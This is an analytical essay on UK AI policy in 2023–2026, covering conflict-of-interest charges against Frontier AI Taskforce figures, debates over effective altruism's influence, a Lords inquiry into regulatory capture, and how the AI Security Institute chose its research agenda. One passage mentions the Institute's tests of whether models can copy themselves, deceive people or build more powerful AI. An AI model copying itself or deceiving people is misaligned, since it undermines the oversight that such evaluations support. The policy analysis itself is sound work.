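The claim about Bengio concerns Google's funding of his institute, Mila, which received $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and another $1.5 million in 2022. Google owns DeepMind, so a scientist who wanted to protect that funding had a reason to be lenient in judging DeepMind's models. But the money went to a large research institute, and Bengio did not spare the industry in public. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, for example. The Citizens didn't identify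 any advice or decision that favoured Google, and conceded that his credentials as a researcher were "unparalleled".

The Citizens did find a personal financial tie to Bengio, though Byline Times left it out. In 2016 Bengio co-founded Element AI, which developed business uses for AI research. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for $230 million, agreed to pay $10 million to key employees including Bengio, and kept him on as a research adviser. ServiceNow has worked with the NHS and several ministries, and The Citizens asked whether this had "any role to play". There is no sign that it did, and buying office software for hospitals was not the Taskforce's job. The £920,000 that DSIT paid Mila for work on Bengio's international report is a much more direct financial tie, but those contracts came after the investigation.

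Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, who had also invested in 2017. These investments gave Clifford no stake in DeepMind, so he would not have made money directly if a DeepMind model passed a test. Still, he was dealing with the labs on Rishi Sunak's behalf, and a founder has good reason to keep his investors happy. The Citizens did not mention that Suleyman was also running another AI lab, Inflection, by then.

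The Citizens also wrote about DeepMind's use of NHS patient data and about Clifford's link to Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former adviser, who had the idea for ARIA. Neither has much to do with the Taskforce. Clifford's own investments in small AI companies would have made a better case, but DSIT did not publish a register of them until a year later.

### "Earning to give" and two different charges

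Byline Times described effective altruism as a movement that "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'". This means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, as Bankman-Fried said he was doing. Earning to give is only one strategy that effective altruists discuss, so this is a poor description of the movement. The Citizens' own report was more accurate, describing a movement that claims to do good in the most logical way possible.

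The mistake matters because earning to give would not explain why effective altruists were working for the government. Someone following that strategy would have stayed at a bank or an AI lab and donated the money. The more relevant idea is that people should choose jobs where they can do the most good. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, where Krueger had been a freelance mentor, promotes this idea. A critic who started from it could reasonably ask whether the movement encouraged its members to seek government posts.

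The other weakness is the report's concluding claim of "combined influence". The evidence on Clifford and Bengio mostly concerns technology companies, and the evidence on Krueger concerns effective-altruist funders. Only Christiano had strong ties to both. The Citizens connected the companies to effective altruism by arguing that "Big Tech bigwigs" drive the movement, and that big companies benefit when talk of doom distracts from their present failings and leads to rules that keep out competitors.

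Some of this is plausible. Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook, and in 2023 the labs and the safety community both wanted governments to pay attention to frontier AI. But Krueger now runs a campaign for enforceable international limits on AI, and told Mattila that the simplest solution would be to get rid of the giant AI data centres, the latest chips and the means of making them. No lab would lobby for that, so counting ties to Google and ties to Open Philanthropy together overstates the case.

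Concern about extinction also reached well beyond the movement. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed the same statement as Bengio by the time Sunak announced the summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Their signatures are good evidence against the claim that only effective altruists believed in the danger, but weaker evidence that the concern arose independently, because Krueger says he initiated the statement and Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety.

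### Critics on the left and right

The charge predates the Taskforce. On 7 April 2023 the left-wing outlet Novara Media published *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023). Tiratelli, a sociologist who has himself given away a tenth of his income since 2014, reported that the all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, had received £242,000 from donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn. He also reported that a new organisation called Labour for the Long Term had given Wes Streeting, then the shadow health secretary, £30,000 for a policy adviser. The organisation denied any alignment with effective altruism and would not name its donors.

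Tiratelli also quoted a Cabinet Office source who described a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres with effective-altruist funding. One example was a mentoring service for officials, whose organiser had taken time off from a civil service job with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism. This suggests that the movement's influence worked through careers and friendships over several years, so a list of one unit's appointees would miss most of it. But the account depends heavily on one unnamed source. Tiratelli's main complaint was that effective altruists favour free-market policies, for example on housing, and he did not argue that they were wrong about AI.

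Critics on the right also made the charge. In December 2023 Spiked (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. In the United States, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked Open Philanthropy's influence in 2025. A spokesperson for the funder told Fortune (2025) that it supported nonpartisan work and that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Sacks is close to technology investors, who tend to fear too much regulation, whereas The Citizens feared that the same network would distract ministers from regulating.

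None of the four people named seems to have replied publicly to The Citizens, and a detailed reply from an effective-altruist writer is also hard to find. The nearest equivalent comes from Canada, where the newspaper The Logic ran a similar article. AIGS Canada, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, objected in *AIGS’s rebuttal to The Logic’s article “Doom Inc.”* that the newspaper had insinuated bad motives in people worried about AI. That is a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't address who was funding whom.

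### Does talk of catastrophe help AI companies?

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountable uses of AI, has made the most careful philosophical case against the movement's influence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to how some effective altruists multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. If 10 trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 million lives on average. It therefore ranks far above a project that protects 50,000 people from false accusations of benefit fraud. But if it lowers the chance by only one in a trillion, it saves ten lives on average, and nobody can measure which figure is right. The paper also argues that such calculations don't properly account for rights, which shouldn't simply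 be outweighed by benefits to other people.

This is a strong objection to the calculation, but ministers can worry about AI and biological weapons without making it. A man-made epidemic that killed 10,000 people next year would be a disaster on any view of ethics. To apply the objection to the Taskforce, a critic would need to show that its staff had set priorities by counting future generations, but its published reasons concerned cyberattacks and biological threats. The paper's example of a direct channel of influence comes from the US, where Open Philanthropy's programme placed a fellow in a senator's office.

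Loi and colleagues also explain why companies might like talk of extinction. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. The risk therefore costs them nothing today, whereas rules against discrimination or manipulation would cost them money.

The argument leaves out a third possibility, that a government takes the danger seriously enough to delay or ban a product. At least one large company found the subject inconvenient. In *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a former official remembers Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining about the government's focus on safety and saying, "You're putting people off AI."

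The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, offers another example, though its argument is different. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes by imposing basic safety requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry had fought the bill, including companies that had welcomed talk of catastrophe in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two camps were working together.

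AI Now itself argues that concern about existential risk drew governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and relied on the companies' expertise. This argument does not depend on whether anyone belonged to a movement. As evidence, AI Now says that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped set testing standards at the British and American institutes, but both sources it cites concern the American one. The general point still fits Britain, where the Institute can test only the models that labs choose to share.

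The New Statesman's April 2026 investigation leaves out effective altruism almost entirely. Dunn interviewed dozens of officials, advisers and MPs, and argues that AI companies and their admirers in government have captured Westminster by persuading it to adopt their products. He found more than £476 million of government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. He describes the Institute in passing as "still regarded as a global leader".

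His account gives some support to the part of The Citizens' charge about companies. In 2022 Henry de Zoete, who had worked with OpenAI's Sam Altman in Silicon Valley and now runs the Institute, became a Downing Street adviser. He told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their models, and he arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. The companies were therefore warning officials about their technology before the Taskforce had hired anyone.

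The companies' message to ministers later changed. In 2023, Hassabis briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. In November 2024, he told Keir Starmer's cabinet, whose members faced budget cuts, that AI could bring economic growth and make the state more productive.

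## The House of Lords inquiry into regulatory capture and groupthink

While The Citizens looked for undue influence in the careers of four people, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more interested in how officials get their advice. It held hearings from September to November 2023 on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and on how Britain should respond to them over the next three years. It heard 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence. The committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing".

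The committee described how regulatory capture could happen at DSIT or the Institute. It did not claim that capture had already happened, and it named no decision that had gone wrong as a result. Companies can lobby for rules that suit them. Officials who lack technical knowledge can come to rely on a few private-sector experts for the content of policies and standards. A department can also fall into groupthink, in which one viewpoint dominates and nobody systematically challenges it. The committee cited Parliament's follow-up to the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war on the risk of groupthink. Any of these could lead to rules that favour certain companies. Groupthink is the hardest to detect because it can occur without any financial interest that a register could reveal.

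Some of the committee's evidence that the risk was growing is thin. It cited reports that big technology companies were paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI, but that was in the United States. It also noted that companies were forming groups to represent them, such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but such groups can lobby without capturing regulators.

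Witnesses to the inquiry agreed that the public sector had little expertise in AI and needed closer links with industry, including staff exchanges. The peers then asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, what DSIT was doing to guard against regulatory capture. He offered no new safeguards and talked about removing barriers to innovation for smaller companies. The government was therefore becoming more dependent on industry without planning any extra protection.

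### Witnesses with opposed interests

Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told the committee that large AI companies must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The committee also quoted an October 2023 article by Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. He had a similar worry, warning that big companies might distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks". The institute was not a witness.

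Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute both want to weaken the largest AI companies, though the investor wants lighter rules on AI and the campaigners want governments to restrain the big companies. This shared bias makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is. It is fair evidence that the labs had a motive to shape the rules, but little evidence of whether they had succeeded in Britain, because neither organisation was in a position to know how the Taskforce made its decisions.

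The committee wrote that developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and of closed models, which stay under the company's control, were each seeking favourable rules. Even so, its main recommendation on competition closely follows one company's wording. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which released open models, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended making market competition "an explicit policy objective", but it left out "open innovation" and added that ministers should not favour open models over closed ones. An interested witness can have a good idea, but critics might well have called it capture if DSIT had borrowed a phrase from OpenAI in the same way.

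The peers agreed in part with the start-ups and their investors, but they also called for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be "naïve".

The committee also had a potential conflict of interest. Its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, advised start-ups and was a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, which gave evidence to the inquiry. He agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry and, while it lasted, not to try to influence policy on its core topics. The committee published these terms with its findings, which is roughly the openness it wanted from DSIT about Ian Hogarth.

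### Who counted as an expert

On 12 September 2023, Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had found "one lone researcher" with a machine-learning background at DSIT. Neil Lawrence, a former Amazon researcher who holds the DeepMind professorship of machine learning at Cambridge, sat beside him and replied that such talk made him feel "a little annoyed". Lawrence said he had been working with the government for seven years and was "at the frontier of these technologies".

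Lawrence said this work had been for DSIT, which was only seven months old. According to a correction to the transcript, he had served on the AI Council and on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation under earlier ministries. Both men could be right, because Hogarth was counting employees who could test a frontier model, while Lawrence was counting experts whom ministers could consult. A part-time adviser could not have built the evaluations Hogarth needed before the summit, but could have told him which risks those evaluations would miss.

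Lawrence was not against the Taskforce. He had pressed for projects with backing from the top of government, and had chaired a group for DSIT that suggested work for the Taskforce, including with government call centres. But he objected to how much attention it was getting. The Taskforce's £100 million was small beside the annual budget of roughly £7 billion at UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, and two programmes on trustworthy and responsible AI, worth about £30 million each, had attracted little notice. He also warned that a separate central team absorbs new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation, and asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the work if it was about security.

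The committee quoted Lawrence's warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" alongside complaints that talk of catastrophe was a distraction. But he was talking about big technology companies that wanted to keep their models closed to avoid competition, and he accepted that open models raised serious security questions. His remark supports the committee's worry about competition more than any claim about the Taskforce's staff.

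Hogarth said he had recruited ten people with real frontier expertise. Baroness Harding replied that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force". Hogarth answered that national security experts were working with his researchers, and said he had learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing. He planned to deal with the security risks first and the opportunities later. This was a reasonable plan with the summit seven weeks away, but it meant that experts in other subjects would have to wait.

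### The advisers who lost their seats

Some of those experts had recently held formal roles advising ministers. DSIT closed two advisory bodies in the summer of 2023 as it built up the Taskforce.

| Body | Main subjects | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Council, set up in 2019 | National AI strategy, skills, use of AI by business | DSIT announced its end on 7 July |
| Taskforce's advisory board | AI research, national security, medicine | Taskforce named its members on 7 September |
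| Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Data ethics, algorithms in public services | DSIT disbanded it on 9 September |

Lawrence was interim chair of the Centre's board. According to the committee's dates, DSIT had disbanded the board three days before he appeared beside Hogarth. He told The Record that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand, and that he had "strong suspicions" about it. DSIT made no public announcement, and updated the board's web page without alerting people who had subscribed to news on the topic.

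Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, gave evidence five weeks later. She had co-chaired the 2017 review that led to the AI Council, and had then sat on the Council. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that she could not say whether Britain had "a functioning AI strategy", because the Council no longer met and nobody sent her updates. She thought she was still the government's AI skills champion, but no one had told her whether she was. In her view, ministers had started looking down a "tunnel" of safety and security risks. She worried more about facial recognition, which was already in use and which the government had still not regulated.

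Hall said that widening the Taskforce's work to cover these subjects would be "the wrong thing to do". She wanted a new AI council, perhaps with different members, to hold ministers to their whole strategy. She acknowledged her interest as a former council member, saying "I would say that, of course".

The experts who lost their seats knew about data ethics, skills, education, business and the algorithms that public bodies already used, while those who gained access knew about advanced AI models, cyberattacks, biological threats and intelligence. The first group lost influence more than money, since UK Research and Innovation was still funding university research and a programme to help industry adopt AI. Jeremy Silver, head of the innovation agency Digital Catapult, warned the peers against creating "the wrong impression", though he also said that officials working in his organisation's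 areas had moved to preparing the summit.

Camrose told the committee that DSIT had closed both bodies because it needed to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. Consulting individual experts, as DSIT now planned to do, is quicker than convening a board, but it works only if officials know what to ask. A standing board helps protect against groupthink because it can raise subjects that nobody in the department has thought about.

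Ministers had already begun to sideline the Centre before the Taskforce was created, so the Taskforce was probably not the main reason for the Centre's decline. A former senior official there told The Record that by the time the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers were no longer invested in its work. One of its most developed projects was a standard for telling the public which algorithms public bodies use. According to a former board member, central government had not adopted the standard widely, and ministers did not promote it in their March 2023 white paper on AI, published before Hogarth arrived.

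### What the committee proposed

The committee recommended stronger safeguards in DSIT and the regulators, and suggested four:

- Measuring how new policies and standards affect competition.
- Having people inside and outside the department argue against its plans, a practice known as red teaming.
- Training officials to understand the technology better.
- Publishing proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

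If a lab persuaded officials that every new model needed a £2 million safety test, a company that had spent £100 million on training its model would hardly notice the cost, but a start-up with £5 million in the bank would lose 40% of its money. A competition assessment would show this before the rule took effect. A red team could ask whether the test needed to be so expensive, and better-trained officials could judge the lab's answer. If DSIT published the proposal, the start-up could suggest a cheaper test.

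These safeguards have drawbacks. Consultation can take months, and the government had set up the Taskforce to move fast. Publishing the details of a test for biological weapons knowledge could also help a developer train its model to pass, or give away dangerous information. The committee could have said more about which tests officials should keep secret.

The peers also wanted the Institute to appoint advisers from outside the security field, including ethicists and social scientists, and to take more secondees from industry, universities and civil society. They asked for safeguards on the industry secondments because these could worsen the dependence they were worried about.

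### The government's answer

The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, sent the government's response on 17 April 2024. On regulatory capture, Donelan (2024) agreed that protecting the integrity of the government's work was important, and said that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest. This did not answer the committee's question about how DSIT would test its policies for bias towards existing companies, because a researcher with no conflicts to declare can still write a policy that favours those companies.

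Donelan was more receptive on expertise. She agreed that the Institute needed a wider range of skills and promised to appoint "sociotechnical experts", who study how technology and society affect each other. The Institute had already begun to do this by hiring Chris Summerfield, so the committee may have encouraged the change but probably did not start it.

Baroness Stowell replied on 2 May (Stowell, 2024). She was "disappointed" that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards, and said these needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She again asked the government to make competition an explicit objective, and asked for officials to build it into how they designed and reviewed policies and standards. She added that even an unfounded perception of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

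In a second letter, dated 16 May, Donelan (2024) wrote that competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. She also argued that the government had reduced its reliance on outside experts by hiring its own, "without compromising our impartiality". This is a good answer to the worry about consultants and lobbyists, but a weaker one to the worry about groupthink, because by her account the new staff had experience from leading AI companies, and people can bring a company's assumptions with them, as Geoffrey Irving did.

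Donelan's other defence was that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", but she wrote in the same paragraph that it would provide "foundational insights to our governance regime". A body that decides how to measure danger can greatly affect later rules even if it doesn't write them.

### What has changed since

Six days after Donelan's second letter, Sunak called a general election, which Labour won. The Lords did not debate the committee's findings until 21 November 2024. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell again warned against capture by established technology companies but did not repeat her call for structured challenge or any of the other safeguards. She said she was pleased that DSIT had published the interests of key senior figures, although in May she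 had told Donelan that declarations were not enough.

Stowell also worried that the new Technology Secretary had advocated treating technology companies like nation states. She asked the government to confirm that it meant to deter bad behaviour by big companies, "not defer to it". Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after the inquiry, pointed out that the House had a similar weakness. He said most members left technology to "a small group of usual suspects" and Parliament needed a wider range of opinion.

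The registers that Stowell welcomed are the clearest change since the inquiry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) first published them as a collection on 14 October 2024 and added Hogarth's four days later, 16 months after he became chair. They partly meet the committee's request for openness about senior appointments, which was separate from its four safeguards against capture. But they were incomplete, omitting Matt Clifford's role at Hakluyt Capital.

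The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which became law in May 2024, gave the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over large technology companies. But ministers had introduced the bill before the inquiry began, and the Act does not require officials to check whether their own AI standards favour those companies.

Neither the Conservative government nor its Labour successors seem to have publicly committed to the four safeguards. Some of this work may happen anyway, because departments often consult on draft standards and officials can challenge each other's plans in private. There also seems to be no new body like the one Hall wanted, with a standing duty to examine the government's whole AI strategy. The committee addressed its recommendations to DSIT, so since July 2026 it has been up to the Cabinet Office to decide whether to apply them to the Institute.

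## Did recruits' backgrounds turn the Institute towards catastrophic risk?

The peers feared that a single viewpoint could dominate DSIT's advice on AI. The Taskforce's mission had narrowed by then. In April 2023 ministers wanted the unit to help Britain build and use AI, but by September its job was to test AI for catastrophic risks. In the months between, it had hired several people known for worrying about those risks.

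Rishi Sunak had turned to safety before the Taskforce had a chair or a research team, so the recruits did not start that shift. They had more influence over which risks the unit studied, and most of all over its work on humans losing control of AI.

### Four explanations

The recruits' backgrounds are only one of four plausible explanations for the change.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
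| The recruits brought the agenda with them | The mission changes after they arrive, and the new topics match their earlier research |
| Ministers chose the agenda and hired people to match | Ministers' statements change before the hiring, and the focus may change again when new ministers take over |
| National security officials shaped it | Cyberattacks and biological weapons come first, and subjects far from security get little attention |
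| The unit studied what the labs would let it test | Topics follow the terms of access, and questions that need more than a finished model go unstudied |

All four explanations could be partly true. For example, an adviser might have persuaded Sunak to adopt the agenda, and he might then have hired people who took it further. All four also predict work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so such work is almost useless for choosing between them. The order of events is better evidence, as are topics that only one explanation predicts.

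### How the mission changed in 2023

In April the Taskforce's main purpose was economic. The government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, said the unit would build "sovereign" AI capabilities and spread the use of foundation models across the economy. It would spend its money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, where ministers expected the first pilots within six months. Safety was already part of the plan. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said the Taskforce would prioritise it, but she presented it mainly as a way to get people and businesses to trust AI enough to adopt it.

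Sunak was discussing larger dangers by May. On the 24th he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). When he announced the safety summit on 7 June, the government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned experts' warning the previous week that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do.

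| Date in 2023 | The Taskforce's job, according to the government | Who was in post |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Build national capability, spread the use of AI and make it safe | Donelan; Matt Clifford as temporary adviser; Nitarshan Rajkumar; no chair |
| 24 May | Help improve public services and advance AI safety | Chloe Smith, covering Donelan's maternity leave; still no chair |
| 7 June | Help "build and adopt" safe AI | No change |
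| 18 June | Safety research before the summit as "a key focus", with opportunities still to seize | Ian Hogarth, announced that day as chair |
| 7 September | Evaluate risk at the frontier, under a new name | Donelan again; Hogarth, Ollie Ilott, about ten researchers and the advisory board |
| 19 September | Research safety, strengthen national capability and develop public-sector uses | No change |

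Safety therefore became a priority for ministers in May and early June, before Hogarth took up his post. They could have read his essay on "God-like AI" in April, but if so, he influenced them as a writer, and they hired him knowing his views.

The economic goals faded later, once Hogarth and his recruits were in place. The public-service pilots were due by late October, but he mentioned none in his September report or in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report on 30 October. He was putting the security risks first, as he had told the Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September. A week after that hearing, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement from ministers to MPs, still listed public-sector uses among the unit's jobs.

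This is the best evidence that the recruits changed the mission, because Hogarth was putting off work that ministers still said they wanted. But Sunak had set the summit deadline he was working to. Hogarth also told the peers that his main instruction from the Prime Minister was to quickly build a research team that could help the government find the right guardrails for AI. Sunak then in effect made the delay permanent when he turned the Taskforce into the Institute that autumn. The Institute's stated mission was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and no longer included spreading the use of AI.

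### Who persuaded Sunak?

Sunak seems to have believed in the catastrophic-risk agenda himself. By October 2023 he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

Sunak probably got much of this from the labs. The Star traces the Institute's origin to the May meeting in Downing Street. Sunak recalled the three lab heads telling him that AI was improving ever faster, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace had surprised even them. Henry de Zoete, then a Downing Street adviser, had arranged for officials to hear a warning from OpenAI and Anthropic before the Taskforce hired anyone. The labs' chief executives are therefore more likely to have changed Sunak's mind than the researchers Hogarth hired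 that summer. This supports the critics who worried about company influence more than those who blamed effective altruism.

Two former party leaders, Tony Blair and William Hague, added to the pressure in June with a joint report complaining that the government's AI advisers had overlooked language models until ChatGPT was headline news. James Phillips, a co-author and former Downing Street adviser, said the government had been "blindsided", according to Carter in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*. The report was published after Sunak had announced the summit, so it can't explain that decision, but it shows why ministers might have wanted a new unit with outside experts instead of more advice from existing bodies.

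Rajkumar has the best claim of any recruit to have influenced ministers before they changed course. He was at DSIT by April, and Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" the government's investments in frontier AI safety. UKTN calls him a leading figure behind the summit. If he persuaded ministers to hold it, a recruit did help to set the agenda. There are two reasons to doubt that he did. Donelan, who had recruited him as her own adviser, was on leave in May and June, when the priorities changed. The April announcement, published the month he arrived, was also mostly about adoption, though he may have been too new to affect it. His advice from that spring does not seem to be public.

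Clifford also had an early chance to shape the unit, because he advised Sunak and Donelan on setting it up until they found a chair. The Next Web credits him with building much of the Taskforce. But he invested in start-ups and had an obvious interest in the spread of AI, so his background would have predicted the April mission better than the September one.

Outside the Taskforce, GO-Science (2023), the office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser, consulted more than 50 experts on frontier AI between April and September. The reviewers of *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper from that October, included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano from the Taskforce's advisory board, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers only commented on a draft, but the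 government was clearly not taking all its advice from the safety community.

### The security officials

A good deal of evidence supports the national security explanation. Ministers first announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to their foreign and defence policy. Three of the seven advisory board members worked in national security. Just before the summit, Sunak published an analysis of AI risks. According to the AI Security Institute, it included an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and some of the material had previously been classified.

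But Hogarth's evidence to the Lords suggests that AI researchers, not security officials, started the change. He said "people inside the frontier community" had begun to point out the dangers in cybersecurity and biology. Until then, he added, private companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their own models without any connection to the state's experts. If he was right, security officials supplied knowledge and authority after researchers had warned of the dangers.

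Hogarth had a reason to stress what his recruits had added, and the intelligence agencies rarely publish their own accounts. Neil Lawrence unintentionally supported part of Hogarth's account. He told the peers that the group he had chaired to suggest projects for the Taskforce "did not have a defence idea", so the security focus didn't come from that group. Lawrence suspected that much defence work was already under way elsewhere, but he gave no details.

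### What the Taskforce demonstrated and what the Institute tested

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations on four themes. Three months later Hogarth listed the four areas the Institute would test. Ministers had said little about individual topics, so comparing these lists with the recruits' earlier work is a better way to check the recruits' influence than looking at the general mission.

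| Theme in November 2023 | Testing area in February 2024 | Who had worked on it before |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse: chemical, biological and cyber attacks | Mostly contractors and security officials |
| Societal harm | Societal impacts | Rumman Chowdhury, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems | David Krueger, Christiano, ARC Evals, Apollo Research |
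| Unpredictable progress | None | Hogarth and Clifford, as technology investors |
| None | Safeguards | Chowdhury, who had led a large public event for attacking chatbots |

The safety community's influence was clearest in the tests of autonomous systems. The Institute wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI. ARC Evals specialised in the first of these and Apollo in the second. An intelligence officer who started from known threats would probably not have chosen this combination, and in the spring ministers had spoken of existential threats only in general terms. Without the safety community, the Institute would probably still have tested whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons, but it might have done much less on self-copying and deception.

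The theme of "unpredictable progress" fits the investors better. Hogarth told the peers that the computing power behind AI models had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and that he expected the next generation to cost 10 to 100 times as much. The theme probably dropped off the list because it is a forecast about the whole industry, and nobody can check that by testing one model.

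The Taskforce's demonstration on societal harm is the best evidence that catastrophic risk did not completely take over the agenda. It showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when given clues that the user was working class. Clifford cited this to rebut reports that the summit had left out bias, and he told MPs that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. Emran Mian, the DSIT official beside him, said people had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones. Both men were defending a summit they had helped to organise, and Clifford acknowledged that it had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

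### Access to the labs' models

The labs promised access in June 2023, after Sunak had announced a safety summit, and officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements with three of them in November. Access therefore can't explain why the mission changed. It could help to explain why the new mission lasted, because the nine companies at Bletchley had agreed to testing for the most extreme risks, especially those to national security, which gave the unit a good reason to keep studying them.

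The terms also affected the Institute's methods. Clifford told MPs that the government was not asking for the models' weights "at this stage" because it could test what the public would use. TIME later reported that officials had asked for the weights earlier and the labs had refused. Without the weights, the Institute had to study finished models from the outside. In 2026 its researchers still received no information about how companies trained their leading models, The Star reported. This makes it hard to investigate some of the critics' concerns, such as whose work a company used as training data.

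Lack of access can't explain why the Institute's first published results, in May 2024, included nothing on societal impacts. They covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy. The models tested were already open to the public, so the researchers didn't need anyone's permission to study them. The Institute may have cared less about societal impacts, or it may not have been ready to report on them. Chris Summerfield had only recently arrived to lead that work, and measuring how a chatbot affects people takes longer than asking it questions.

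### Chowdhury's exit and Summerfield's arrival

Chowdhury's short stay is the critics' best example. She had led Twitter's team on the ethics and accountability of its algorithms, and was running Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, the Taskforce announced that she was joining, alongside Jade Leung from OpenAI. Chowdhury was to help develop the Taskforce's work on safety infrastructure and on AI's effects on society.

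Fourteen weeks later, Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue with her other projects. "Partly" implies another reason, which he didn't give. In the same passage he wrote that he had used the months after the summit to focus the team on a core research plan, and her subject may not have been central to it. Hogarth also wrote that the Taskforce had announced her as a research director in October, but its October report had not given her that title, so she and the Taskforce may never have settled what her job was. Chowdhury does not appear to have publicly explained her departure.

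The case against this reading is stronger. In the same paragraph, Hogarth announced that Krueger, the recruit who spoke most openly about extinction, was leaving too, so he was not simply removing people who disagreed with the safety community. That day he also announced Summerfield as a research director responsible for societal impacts. An institute that wanted to abandon work on societal impacts would hardly have assigned one of its three research directors to it.

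But Summerfield's appointment did change what the Institute meant by the subject. Chowdhury specialised in social harm and who should answer for it, while Summerfield is a neuroscientist who studies how people and machines learn and make decisions. Hogarth defined the new testing area as how using AI affects people and what tasks they use it for. He did not mention bias, the subject of the Taskforce's demonstration three months earlier. The Institute was therefore paying less attention to discrimination, as its critics said, although they were wrong to think it studied only catastrophic risk.

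### After Labour took over

Labour won the July 2024 election. If the Institute's focus had depended on Sunak's personal convictions, his successors could easily have ended it.

Peter Kyle, Labour's first Technology Secretary, narrowed the Institute's remit on paper. On 14 February 2025 he replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The change reversed Clifford's position that bias was a safety matter, and shows that ministers could still redirect the Institute.

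The Institute's research changed less than its new name suggests. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 AI systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The work covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous skills, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. On societal impacts, it found that more than a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact. It also studied how persuasive models are about politics, and how readily people let AI agents carry out high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. The report's main findings did not cover bias.

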